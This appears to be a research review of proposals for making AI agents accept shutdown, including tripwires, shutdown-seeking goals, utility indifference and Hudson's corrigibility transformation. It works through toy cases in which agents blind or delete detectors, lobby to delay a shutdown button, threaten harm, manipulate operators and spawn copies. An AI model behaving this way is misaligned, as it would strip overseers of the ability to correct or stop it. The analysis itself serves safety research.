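Holtman keeps the assumption separate from the agent's beliefs. The agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to build a planning world, which the designer has deliberately made inaccurate. The short-sighted agent's planning world ends after *N* steps, and another version leaves out the effect of the stop button. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. It might learn a model of its own behaviour, but the design never uses that model for planning, so evidence that the agent keeps acting can't affect the scores.

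Some people argue that a clever enough agent would realise that its limits stand in the way of its goal and remove them. Holtman answers that this objection confuses two agents, because only the one in the planning world has the goal. This answer is convincing if the program works this way, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that had learned to plan during training and whose designers couldn't tell which future it was using.

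Even when the separation holds, the scores are correct only for a future that won't happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in their oracle. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, with feedback only on predictions that nobody read. When people did read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, people reading the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones.

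An agent that keeps acting can add to its errors at every step. After launching its program, the AI is still running, and it scores its next action as if it were about to shut down. Doing nothing scores 8. Launching a second copy of the program scores 9.6, assuming that the copies crash independently and don't interfere with each other, and a third copy raises this to 9.92. The AI keeps adding copies because it chooses as if it will never get to check whether the first one crashed, whereas an AI that expected to be running the next day would launch one copy and check.

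Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a series of answers can be dangerous even if each is safe by itself, so they insist that an oracle's reward cover only its next answer. They had in mind an oracle that follows a plan. The AI with the records has no plan for its later actions, but the copies still accumulate.

The designer must also specify what other people do after the imagined stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people react to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The AI might also expect the company to start a replacement that finishes moving the records. Taking the first small step and doing nothing would then both score about 10. The AI would no longer have a reason to prefer the launch, but it would have little reason to work and some reason to influence its replacement.

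Giving the agent a false belief that it always stops after one action creates different problems. The agent has proof that the belief is wrong as soon as it remembers taking an earlier action. The designer could erase its memory, but the half-moved records would still be evidence that something had already acted. Making the agent assign a probability of exactly 1 to stopping would protect the belief, but such certainty leads to the reckless bets that Thornley warned about. The agent would hand over tomorrow's access to its own controls for a trivial gain today.

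An agent that takes an action and then shuts down has no reason to protect its goals, just like a one-step agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a similar result for an agent that ignores how rewriting itself would change its later actions. Such an agent may therefore rewrite itself at any step. An agent that keeps running but scores its actions as if it would shut down afterward also has no reason to protect its goals.

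This indifference helps when people want to correct the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game with rocks and diamonds in which an agent that foresees changes to its objective avoids the user so that it can keep gathering rocks. An agent that scores every action as its last has no reason to avoid the user. It also has no reason to constrain its future self, which *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) warns some agents might do.

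An agent that shuts down after acting may still have a reason to help later copies of itself. *problems with counterfactual oracles* considers an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current step. A clever enough oracle would realise that after its shutdown, an almost identical version will probably face a similar question. If it wanted that version to succeed too, it would have a reason to escape.

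One commenter replied that this depends on the oracle's decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. Functional and updateless decision theory treat a choice as settling what every agent with the same program does in the same position. Suppose an oracle loses 1 point by leaving a hidden note, and the next version gains 3 points from it. A causal oracle that cares only about its own step won't leave one. An oracle using functional decision theory reasons that if its program leaves notes, the previous version will have left one for it. This policy gains it 3 − 1 = 2 points, so it leaves the note even though it doesn't care what happens to the next version.

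Another participant accepted that a causal agent with a one-step reward wouldn't care about its future versions, but this doesn't make *V* safe, because *V* counts results long after the current step. If a causal agent expects people to restart it after the imagined stop, it will leave a note to help the restarted copy finish the job, just as it would launch a program to finish it.

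## Tripwires the agent knows about

An agent that stops after every action, or when a timer runs out, stops whether or not anything has gone wrong. A tripwire stops an agent only when the agent does something its designer regards as a bad sign. In Bostrom's version, the operators keep their tripwires secret, but an agent that can read may learn that such tripwires exist.

Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts, and a detector shuts it down if it moves money without permission. If the agent knows about the detector and expects a higher score from shutting down than from carrying on, it can move a cent to the wrong account to set the detector off. If it expects a higher score from carrying on, it can disable the detector. It can also let the detector gradually stop working. Suppose the company opens a new account every month, and the detector covers only the accounts that somebody has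 added to a list. An agent that gets no points for updating the list won't update it, and after a year it could move money unnoticed from twelve accounts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent will probably want either to prevent or to cause its own shutdown if it doesn't treat being switched off as evidence that it has misjudged its goal. A tripwire provides weaker evidence than a person's decision, because the detector fires whenever its condition holds, even when the person who set it would have made an exception. An agent that was unsure what people wanted might still bypass the detector if it believed the alarm was false.

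A one-step agent has no reason to seek or disable the detector if doing either would benefit it only later. But if booking an invoice scores 3 and updating the detector's list scores 0, the agent books invoices and lets the detector go out of date.

The agent may even speed up the decay. Ryan Carey points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that an agent with no preference about its shutdown button might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. If deleting the detector frees enough memory to book more invoices straight away, for a score of 3.3, a one-step agent deletes it. A penalty above 0.3 for deleting the detector would prevent this.

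The designer can also give points for upkeep. A one-step agent will update the list if doing so scores more than 3. For a far-sighted agent, the score must also stay below 6, or the agent will spend one step opening a needless account and the next adding it to the list. The designer has to think of every kind of upkeep the detector will need. It may be easier for people to do the maintenance themselves, provided they notice when something breaks.

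### Switching the rewards after a violation

One forum proposal is meant to make the agent cooperate with its tripwire. Once a detector confirms a violation, the agent's rewards change so that shutting down scores higher than anything else. The proposer expected the agent to resist an ordinary kill switch but to shut down willingly under the new rewards. The proposer did not specify how the detector would work or how to protect it.

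A commenter replied that the agent will compare the two sets of rewards in advance. It will commit a violation on purpose if it expects to score more after the change, and fool the detector if it expects to score more without it.

To test this, suppose the bookkeeping agent has one job and its run ends when the job is done. Doing the job honestly scores 60, and using money it has no permission to move raises the score to 80. Blinding the detector lowers the score by 5. If the detector catches the agent, the job scores 0 and shutting down scores *s*.

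| Plan | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job honestly | 60 | 60 |
| Move the money and get caught | 10 | 100 |
| Blind the detector, then move the money | 75 | 75 |

The commenter is right about this agent. When *s* is 10, the agent blinds the detector, and when *s* is 100, it gets itself caught. No value of *s* makes it do the job honestly, because blinding the detector and moving the money always scores 15 points more than honest work.

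However, the reply depends on the agent gaining something from the violation. If moving the money adds nothing to the score, the agent does the job honestly as long as *s* is below 60. False alarms would give it a small reason to interfere with the detector. With *s* at 10 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the honest job's expected score falls from 60 to 57.5, so the agent would blind the detector if doing so lowered its score by less than 2.5 points.

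Tripwires are meant for agents that gain from violations. Another participant pointed out that a designer needs a tripwire only if the utility function is wrong, and a wrong utility function may well reward harmful actions. So the agent is most likely to leave the detector alone when its utility function is right and the designer doesn't need a tripwire.

Shutting down only has to score more than the agent's other options after a violation. A hospital is the best place to be after a car crash, but people don't crash their cars to get there. The same participant therefore went too far in calling it self-contradictory to give a state a high reward while not wanting the agent to reach it. The participant did accept a similar point, that shutting down could score well compared with the states around it if all of them scored much less than never coming near a violation. Such scores would stop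 the agent from seeking the tripwire, but it could still have a reason to blind the detector, as the column for *s* = 10 shows.

The proposer next suggested a trap door. Before a violation, the agent can't get the reward for shutting down. It is also forbidden to commit violations by a rule outside its utility ordering, so no number of points can make a violation worthwhile. After a violation, the old rewards end permanently and shutting down scores highest.

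A prohibition like this would stop the agent from seeking the tripwire whatever the value of *s*, but it would protect the detector only if blinding the detector also counted as a violation. It has the same problem as an absolute ban on tampering, since every action carries a tiny chance of being a violation. The trap door also matters only once the prohibition has failed, and an agent that has learned the rule badly enough to move the money may not have learned to leave the detector alone.

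The critic answered that the agent can reach and recognise the states around the switch, so its present utility function must assign them some value. This is correct for a far-sighted agent. If it has to choose between a plan with a 1% chance of a violation and a less rewarding plan with none, it must rank them somehow, and putting every risky plan last is still a ranking. The critic thought that unless designers gave the agent false beliefs about what could happen to it, it would seek or avoid the switch more than they wanted.

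A tripwire can work on a one-step agent without giving it false beliefs. Suppose the bookkeeping agent now gets its points daily: 3 for an honest day, 4 for a day when it moves money without permission, and 0 for a day spent blinding the detector. It moves the money on the first day, because 4 is more than 3. The detector fires, and the next day the agent shuts down, because no other action scores. The tripwire works whether *s* is 1 or 1,000, because the agent never compares *s* with the work it will miss. But the company still loses the money once, and some violations do lasting damage the first time.

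The proposer then limited the idea to systems with fixed objectives and an architecture that people enforce from outside. The critic replied that people could turn such systems off. That reply seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, given the tests in which language models resisted shutdown. Finally, the proposer suggested that crossing the forbidden boundary should both give the agent the highest possible score and shut it down. An agent that had decided to break its rules would then have no need to seize power, because it could get everything it wanted by crossing the boundary. This version is no longer meant to stop such an agent from seeking the tripwire.

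### Giving the agent the goal of shutting down

Goldstein and Robinson develop the same idea in more detail. An AI whose only final goal is shutdown would be useless if it could reach its off button, so they propose putting barriers in its way, which they call an unfriendly environment. For example, the operators could keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. An AI that can't hack has to complete the tasks, but if it learns to hack, it will open the safe and turn itself off. For an AI that mustn't go online, they suggest putting the shutdown instructions on a website.

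They claim three benefits for this arrangement. One is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computing power, and could train the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They accept that the AI might learn to value pressing the button rather than being shut down, and might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

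They also expect less of what they call entrenchment. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has, so it may use up more and more resources checking. An AI that has shut down can't check anything. And an AI that is still running can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be sure that it exists.

Goldstein and Robinson think the tripwire is perhaps the biggest benefit of giving an AI the goal of shutting down. Conitzer, who makes a similar proposal, describes it as a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed. Such an AI has no reason to disable the mechanism and would repair it if it broke. It would also welcome a mechanism that shut it down too early, so people still have to make sure that the barriers to shutdown are high enough. Goldstein and Robinson say the AI might also resist attempts to remove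 its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

The argument about entrenchment covers only what happens after shutdown. Before then, the AI may foresee that somebody could turn it back on. Goldstein and Robinson think that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might set up defences for while it is off, and that one seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to. Readers of a draft objected that an AI seeking permanent shutdown would have reason to get rid of anyone who could restart it. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI that tried to disempower humanity first would risk being stopped, so it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown straight away.

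The strength of this reply depends on how likely people are to restart the AI. If the chance is 5%, the AI has a 95% chance of staying off if it presses the button now, so a plan to disempower people first would have to work more than 95% of the time to be the better option. If the chance is 60%, the plan only has to work more than 40% of the time. People who had found the AI useful would be tempted to restart it.

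A designer could instead give points for the act of shutting down and none for staying off. The AI would then have no reason to resist a restart, but a far-sighted one might arrange for people to restart it so that it could shut down again. Goldstein and Robinson mention the danger that training could produce an AI that tries to shut down as many times as possible.

The same difficulty came up in the discussion of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post about a similar scheme, named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. The post suggests giving the AI puzzles that let it shut itself down if it solves one. They should be hard enough that the AI prefers its assigned work, but easy enough that it solves one before it becomes dangerous. One puzzle might lie just outside the subject the AI is supposed to think about, and another might be visible only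 to an AI that understands its own situation. The poster admits that there may be no puzzles of the right difficulty, and that an AI with feelings might suffer from wanting not to exist.

One commenter argued that nearly every version of the goal would lead the AI to destroy the world before shutting down, to make sure that it never ran again. The commenter made an exception for an extremely short-sighted AI, but thought even that might build a second AI to destroy it. The poster replied that they had meant a very short-sighted AI. But an AI that looked only one step ahead wouldn't do a month's work to earn access to its off button, so its designer would have to reward the work directly.

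### Threats

Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI that wanted its shutdown button pressed might do harm to get people to press it. One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft observed that killing thousands of people would certainly get an AI shut down.

Another reader explained why threats from an AI that wants to be shut down would be worse than threats from other AIs. Suppose an AI that wants to make staples threatens to blow up a building unless somebody gives it $100 for its factory. People will try to shut it down, which it badly wants to avoid, so it has a reason not to make the threat. If the AI wants to be shut down, the natural response to its threat is to do what it demands. People can also be more confident that giving in will end the danger, which makes them more likely to do it.

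One suggestion is that people commit to giving in to every plausible threat from such an AI by shutting it down. The AI would then not need to carry out its threats, but it could also avoid all its work by making a threat.

Goldstein and Robinson see manipulation as a sign that the designers have built the environment badly, a mistake they can correct on the next attempt. In their example, an AI meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The designers then change the incentives and start again. This is reasonable for pictures, but if an AI killed people to get itself turned off, its designers couldn't undo the harm, even though they would learn from it.

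Their main suggestion for changing the incentives is a slow shutdown. When the AI misbehaves, its operators reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can't do anything to speed up the shutdown. If the AI could get shut down by doing a month's work, the slow shutdown would have to last longer than a month, or misbehaving would still be quicker. The operators would also have to keep to the schedule. If the AI could start some harm that would continue until it was completely off, it would expect them to abandon the schedule and shut it off immediately.

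A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks* had the opposite worry, that the AI would refuse to work. People would build such an AI only because they expected it to work in exchange for being shut down. An AI that would rather not exist might therefore do best to be the kind that never cooperates, because then nobody would build it. The commenter thought the idea could work, at most, as a fire alarm. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable systems that all want to shut down, and stop when one managed to shut itself down.

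Goldstein and Robinson also consider using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and giving the finished systems ordinary goals. This would reduce the safety tax, but they accept that the finished systems would have no tripwire. Thorstad argues that researchers need to know how much AI systems resist shutdown, and why, to judge whether a safety tax is worthwhile.

### An easy way out

Conitzer tries to make it easier for the AI to shut itself down than to cause trouble. He places it inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak, and the outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. The off switch is between them. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down with that switch. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help people through a narrow channel such as text messages.

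Every ability that would worry the designers should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. To guard against unrestricted internet access, the designers create a public website, tell the AI about it and shut the AI down if anybody visits the site. To guard against manipulation, they set puzzles about what other people think. Solving a puzzle opens the inner sandbox and should be easier than manipulating a real person.

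This might deal with an AI that needed to understand people well to manipulate them. It would do less about crude threats, because any AI that can write a business letter can write a ransom note. If the puzzles were easy enough to release every AI with that ability, no AI would be left to write business letters.

One of Conitzer's many worries is that an AI that learned in training to complete every objective might put off shutting down until it had done its secondary job as well as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another reason for delay, which is that an AI with the goal of shutting down may come to value the steps that lead there for their own sake. If it gets 1 point for each approach to the switch and 10 for pressing it, it scores 11 by approaching once and pressing, but 12 by approaching twelve times and never pressing.

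A shutdown-seeking AI might also launch other AIs before it shut down, to make sure the shutdown succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to give its successors the same goal, because it would face the same risk of losing control of them that people face. But it needs that control only until it is off, and what they do afterwards doesn't matter to its goal. Conitzer adds that an AI using functional decision theory might help similar AIs shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. He suggests making the AI's goal to shut down without help from other AIs.

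The designers may also give the inner barrier the wrong strength. If it is too strong, the AI could learn to manipulate people before it can get past it. After an AI shuts itself down, its developers may be tempted to strengthen the barrier and try again, until they have a dangerous AI that can't reach the switch. Or people could depend on an AI for years, then lose it when it gets past the barrier. To reduce this risk, Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

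He describes the conditions under which the scheme would prevent dangerous AI altogether. Suppose hacking ability becomes dangerous at level 8, and level 6 is enough to escape from the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at level 7 before they build a stronger one. That AI must immediately leave the sandbox and press the button, and the developers must then stop. If the same holds for every dangerous combination of abilities, nobody builds a dangerous AI.

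The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they are demanding, as Conitzer says. A jump from level 5 to level 9 would skip the warning, and developers who patched the sandbox and carried on would ignore it. Assuming that the AI presses the button immediately also means assuming that training gave it exactly the intended goal.

Conitzer also asks whether adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures could at least do no harm. He thinks nobody can prove this in general, because an AI that escaped control might turn out well for people. The threats suggest a more worrying reason to doubt it, since an AI without this goal would not do harm to get itself turned off.

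The shutdown website also needs maintenance, and the AI can't repair it without being able to reach it, even though it would prefer the site to work. If the site goes offline and the AI later gains internet access, it will have to look for another way to shut itself down when it is already outside both sandboxes.

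## Correcting scores so that the button makes no difference

An AI that wants either to shut down or to keep running has a reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. A designer can try to remove that reason by correcting the AI's scores so that it expects to score equally well whether or not the button is pressed. The AI can still plan arbitrarily far ahead.

### Compensation for a press

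Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, pays the agent for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues adapted it to their three-step game. With $a_1$ as the agent's first action, they combined the normal utility function, $U_N$, and the shutdown one, $U_S$, like this:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

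$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[\,U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[\,U_S\mid \text{press};\,a_1]$$

If the button is pressed, the correction *f* adds the score the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Since *f* depends only on the first action, it is already fixed when the agent chooses its second. The agent then shuts down because that option scores highest under $U_S$.

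The designer no longer has to guess the right reward for shutting down. The coffee robot now expects 10 points from leaving its switch alone and 9 from disabling it. If the kitchen's coffee is worth 20 points hot and 19 lukewarm, the robot expects 20 and 19 instead, and it still leaves the switch alone.

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and is certain that nobody will.

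Acting on that certainty leaves the agent unprepared for a press. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building project worth 100 points. Adding a routine that stops the machines after a press would take effort worth 1 point. Without the routine, the machines would keep running after a press, an outcome that $U_S$ scores at −1,000. The agent leaves the routine out because *f* makes up the difference. It expects 100 points without the routine and 99 with it, whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice no matter how little effort it saves or how bad the failed shutdown would be.

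The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. If it watches, it expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

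The philosopher David Lewis criticised evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence of, for recommending this kind of "managing the news". This behaviour would be dangerous in an agent whose decisions involved more than a coin. The agent could take a gamble that is unlikely to succeed and make sure the button is pressed whenever it fails, doing damage if necessary. And if it knew that people would press the button after something it considers very good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

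To calculate *f*, the agent has to predict how much it would achieve if nobody pressed the button, and what it would do if somebody did. Even if a prediction is wrong, the agent stays indifferent to the button as long as it plans with the same prediction, because it expects the compensation to equal its loss. But it stops being indifferent if a separate program sets the compensation using a different prediction. In the ten-step example, where nine steps of work remain after the press, a program that valued those steps at 6 points would give the agent a reason to prevent the press.

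### When tampering brings a slight gain

The proof shows that the agent won't give up utility to tamper with the button, but it doesn't cover tampering that gains the agent at least as much utility as it loses. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an AI that chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a human, and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the AI counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human advises. The error coincides with the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can add.

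Now suppose the risky path passes through a checkpoint where the human can order a shutdown. The programmers hard-code the AI to obey such orders, and give it as many points for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The AI goes through the checkpoint if a detour would lower its expected score by a trivial amount, which lets the human average 0.9, but it takes the detour if that would raise its expected score by a trivial amount, and then the human can't do better than break even.

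The designer could try to keep the AI exactly indifferent to the detour as well. Carey points out that the AI's choice would then be undefined. The human could break the tie, but the AI would be tied between shutting down and its best alternative whenever it could shut down, so it would ask the human about everything.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same dividing line in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to change when people press a button that signals the end of petrol production. Electric cars always score 1, while petrol cars score 2 before the press and −2 afterwards. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever lobbying worked at all. When each round of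 lobbying delayed the press by two steps, people never pressed the button during the run.

Holtman's correction pays the agent once, at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world just after the press, and $V_N$ and $V_S$ are the totals the agent would expect from *x* onward under the old and new scores, respectively. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars, at all five lobbying strengths shown. Basing the compensation on the state at the time of the press also removes the reason to build the coin-watching arm. If the coin has already landed tails, normal work from there is worth nothing, so the compensation is zero too.

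Holtman then let the agent press or disable the button during the third step, and varied how this tampering affected the number of cars the agent built in that step. If tampering lowered output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If output stayed the same, it had no preference. If tampering raised output by 1%, it tampered, and was equally willing to press the button or disable it.

Holtman's answer is to make tampering difficult. A remote centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat a missing signal as a press of the button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This is a sensible precaution, but the designers still face much the same task as setting a penalty, since they have to be sure that no way of getting the key is easy enough to be worthwhile for the agent.

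The simulated agent runs a copy of its small world, so it predicts the future perfectly, including when people will press the button. But it invests as if they never will. In one run, it stopped production in the sixth step to double the output of its petrol line, and people pressed the button before it had built a single car on the improved line. In another, it was going to lose its ability to build electric cars and could have prevented this by giving up one petrol car. It didn't, and it built nothing after the tenth step.

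This resembles the neglected upkeep of tripwires, and Holtman adds a penalty to deal with it. The agent loses 10,000 points whenever it could not earn at least 5 under the scores that apply after a press. It then protects its electric line, and if it builds a second petrol line, it builds one that it can stop. But it would still have no reason to avoid an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the new scores count finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer assistants they can stop, since an agent may later want to give an assistant other work. That seems likely for many assistants, but an agent that is sure it will always want petrol engines has no such reason to prefer a line it can stop.

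An agent might also remove its own correction. Soares and colleagues had assumed that nothing in the world could alter the agent's utility function. Holtman modelled the function as part of the world, where the agent or others could change it, and proved that the agent has an incentive to preserve it, including the part that applies after the button is pressed. But a large enough offer can outweigh this incentive. In the simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press.

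A penalty of 10,000 points for any such change raised the number of cars needed to offset one to about 5,000. It also made the agent vulnerable to blackmail. The agent would hand over two cars, worth 4 points in total, to anyone who threatened to alter its function and had more than a 0.04% chance of doing it.

### Imagining the button held fixed

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a method of this kind, causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor (2016). The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

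$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_N\mid do(\text{no press})]+\mathbb{E}[\,U_S\mid do(\text{press})]$$

The symbol *do* stands for an intervention. An agent that conditions on no press considers only the futures in which nobody presses the button, and evaluates how well it does in them. An agent that intervenes imagines somebody holding the button in place while everything that doesn't depend on the button happens as usual. Once the arm is built, conditioning on no press rules out the coin having landed tails, whereas under the intervention it still lands tails half the time.

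The following table compares the two methods on the coin and the building project. The arm now takes 1 point's worth of effort to build, and a complete shutdown scores 0.

| First action | Conditioning on no press | Intervening on the button |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 9 | 4 |
| Write the routine that stops the machines | 99 | 99 |
| Leave the routine out | 100 | −900 |

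An agent that conditions builds the arm and leaves out the routine. An agent that intervenes does not build the arm, because both parts of its score hold the button fixed, so it gains nothing by influencing the button. It does include the routine, to prepare for a press, because one part of its score is always calculated as if the button had been pressed.

Carey and Everitt judge these methods by three properties. An agent is obedient if it would shut down, along with anything it has built, whenever a person asked. It ensures vigilance if the person always asks it to shut down when, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her. It is cautious if shutting it down would leave her no worse off than some neutral level. They prove that an agent with all three properties leaves her no worse off than that level on average.

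Causal indifference provably leads to obedience if vigilance and caution are assumed. The agent loses *k* points if it fails to shut down after a request. As long as at least one plan keeps the agent able to obey, a large enough *k* makes it choose such a plan. Suppose the work can gain or lose at most 10 points, and every disobedient plan has at least a 1% chance of failing to shut down. Any *k* above 2,000 is then enough, because a disobedient plan loses more than 20 points on average, and the work scores of two plans can differ by at most 20.

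The proof for utility indifference needs stronger assumptions. The agent must still be able to obey after whatever first action it prefers, which rules out the machines without a stopping routine. Every plan must also leave some chance of a press and some chance of no press, since otherwise the agent has no cases from which to calculate one of its expectations. An agent that intervenes doesn't need this second assumption, because it can evaluate either outcome even if its plan makes that outcome impossible.

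A large *k* also has a drawback. When *k* is 2,000, removing a 1% chance of a failed shutdown is worth 20 points, twice the value of the best possible result of the work. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. Suppose a site manager will ask for a shutdown only if she hears about a gas leak, and the effort of telling her would lower the agent's score by 1 point. The score already includes one future in which she asks and one in which she doesn't, whatever the agent tells her. Telling her would gain the agent nothing, so it keeps quiet.

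Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which a causally indifferent AI manipulates its operator and then obeys whatever she says. The operator wants a shutdown half the time and, unless the AI manipulates her, asks for one exactly when she wants it. The AI manipulates her because its own objective favours manipulation, not to avoid a shutdown request. Her average utility is −¼, which is worse than if the AI had just shut down.

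They suggest requiring all three properties directly and letting the agent pursue its goal only within those limits. But checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what the person values, and they acknowledge that a designer who could specify those values could simply build an agent to pursue them.

A causally indifferent agent has to predict how well it would work if nobody asked it to stop, and how reliably it would stop if somebody did. The second prediction can be wrong because it ignores people's reasons for asking. Suppose people press the button only when there is a fire, which happens 1% of the time, and a low-effort stopping routine fails in a fire. When the agent imagines an intervention that presses the button, the chance of fire stays at 1%, so the routine seems 99% reliable. In reality, it would fail every time people used the button. If a fireproof routine takes 2 more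 points of effort, the agent writes it only if *k* is above 200. With *k* set at 100, the agent would choose the low-effort routine and fail to stop in every real emergency, even though it would pass nearly every drill.

### Scoring each action as if the agent could refuse

If a utility function scores each action by its forecast outcome, even a one-step agent will disable its shutdown button, because the forecast includes the risk of shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the forecast but removes that risk from it. The method also covers changes to an agent's goal, and Hudson treats shutdown as one such change, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately.

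The construction begins by giving the agent a way to refuse any official request at no cost. An agent with an ordinary goal would use it. It would refuse every request, but it would no longer have a reason to spend anything on disabling its switch or misleading people. Hudson then builds a new score from the old goal. Each action gets the total that the agent would expect under the old goal if it took that action and refused any request that came. The agent gets this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting:

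$$R_C(s,a,i)=Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } i=\text{accept}\\ 0 & \text{if } i=\text{refuse}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, *i* is the decision about requests, and *Q* is the expected total under the old goal. The agent is a one-step agent because it looks only at its immediate score, but that score includes everything it could go on to achieve. A score calculated as if the agent would stop after each action would leave out those later achievements.

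Here are the coffee robot's options, with *δ* set at 1.

| Off switch | Request to stop | Score under the old goal | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave it alone | Accept | 8 | 11 |
| Disable it | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable it | Accept | 9 | 10 |

The robot leaves the switch alone under both the old goal and the transformed score, but it refuses to stop under the old goal and stops when asked under the transformed score. Any positive bonus gives the same result. The method also handles the coin, because the agent's own decision to refuse isn't evidence about how the coin landed, so the arm leaves the expected value at 5.

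Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where official requests never changed its goal. The transformed goal meets this definition because every score is calculated as if the request will be refused, and a refusal leaves the goal unchanged. Hudson also proved that, until a request arrives, an agent with the transformed goal scores as well on the old goal as an agent that still has the old goal.

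The theorem assumes that the old goal places no value on which goal the agent has, so it doesn't cover an agent that values remaining a paperclip maximiser for its own sake. Its performance comparison also assumes that the world treats the agent the same way whichever goal it has, apart from the effect of refusing requests. People might cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct, which would break this assumption, but in the transformed agent's favour.

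Hudson's definition concerns the agent's reasons for acting, so an agent can satisfy it and still break its off switch. Suppose the coffee robot can use parts from the switch to make slightly better coffee, worth 10.1 in total. Disabling the switch and accepting requests then scores 11.1, and leaving the switch alone scores 11. The robot takes the switch apart, but it would do the same in a world without requests, so its goal still counts as corrigible. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent requests without lowering the agent's score. Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the official channels does lower the score, a precaution that Holtman's factory also needed.

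The agent has to predict what it would achieve if it refused every request and kept pursuing the old goal, even though it will accept them. Hudson points out that errors in this prediction don't weaken the incentive to accept. The agent uses the same estimate for accepting and refusing, so the bonus always makes accepting score higher.

Errors can still affect whether the coffee robot disables the switch. Suppose it wrongly believes that its refusals sometimes fail. If it thinks they fail more than half the time, it expects less from leaving the switch alone than the 9 points it would get by disabling it, so it disables the switch and then accepts any request that still gets through. If disabling the switch loses it only 0.1 points, the robot is indifferent when it believes that 5% of refusals fail, and it disables the switch if it believes the rate is any higher. The designers therefore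 have to give the agent a veto over its own shutdown and convince it that the veto works.

An agent rewarded according to its own forecasts might also try to make them more optimistic. Hudson identifies this as a fault of utility indifference, where an agent could gain by raising its own expectations before a shutdown. The transformation avoids this by rewarding the agent after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out. Any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to raise that reward, and a one-step agent does not optimize for later rewards.

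### Two tests in small grids

Hudson trained small neural networks to reach a goal square, worth 32 points, by crossing two tiles that each had a 90% chance of shutting them down. One tile stood for a legitimate shutdown command and the other for an illegitimate one. The agents could disable either tile by pressing a button, and most of them could also refuse the legitimate command. Hudson compared transformed agents, which got a bonus of 8 for accepting, to ordinary agents, agents that couldn't refuse, and agents that earned an extra 2 or 128 points for a legitimate shutdown. There were 64 training runs for each kind of agent.

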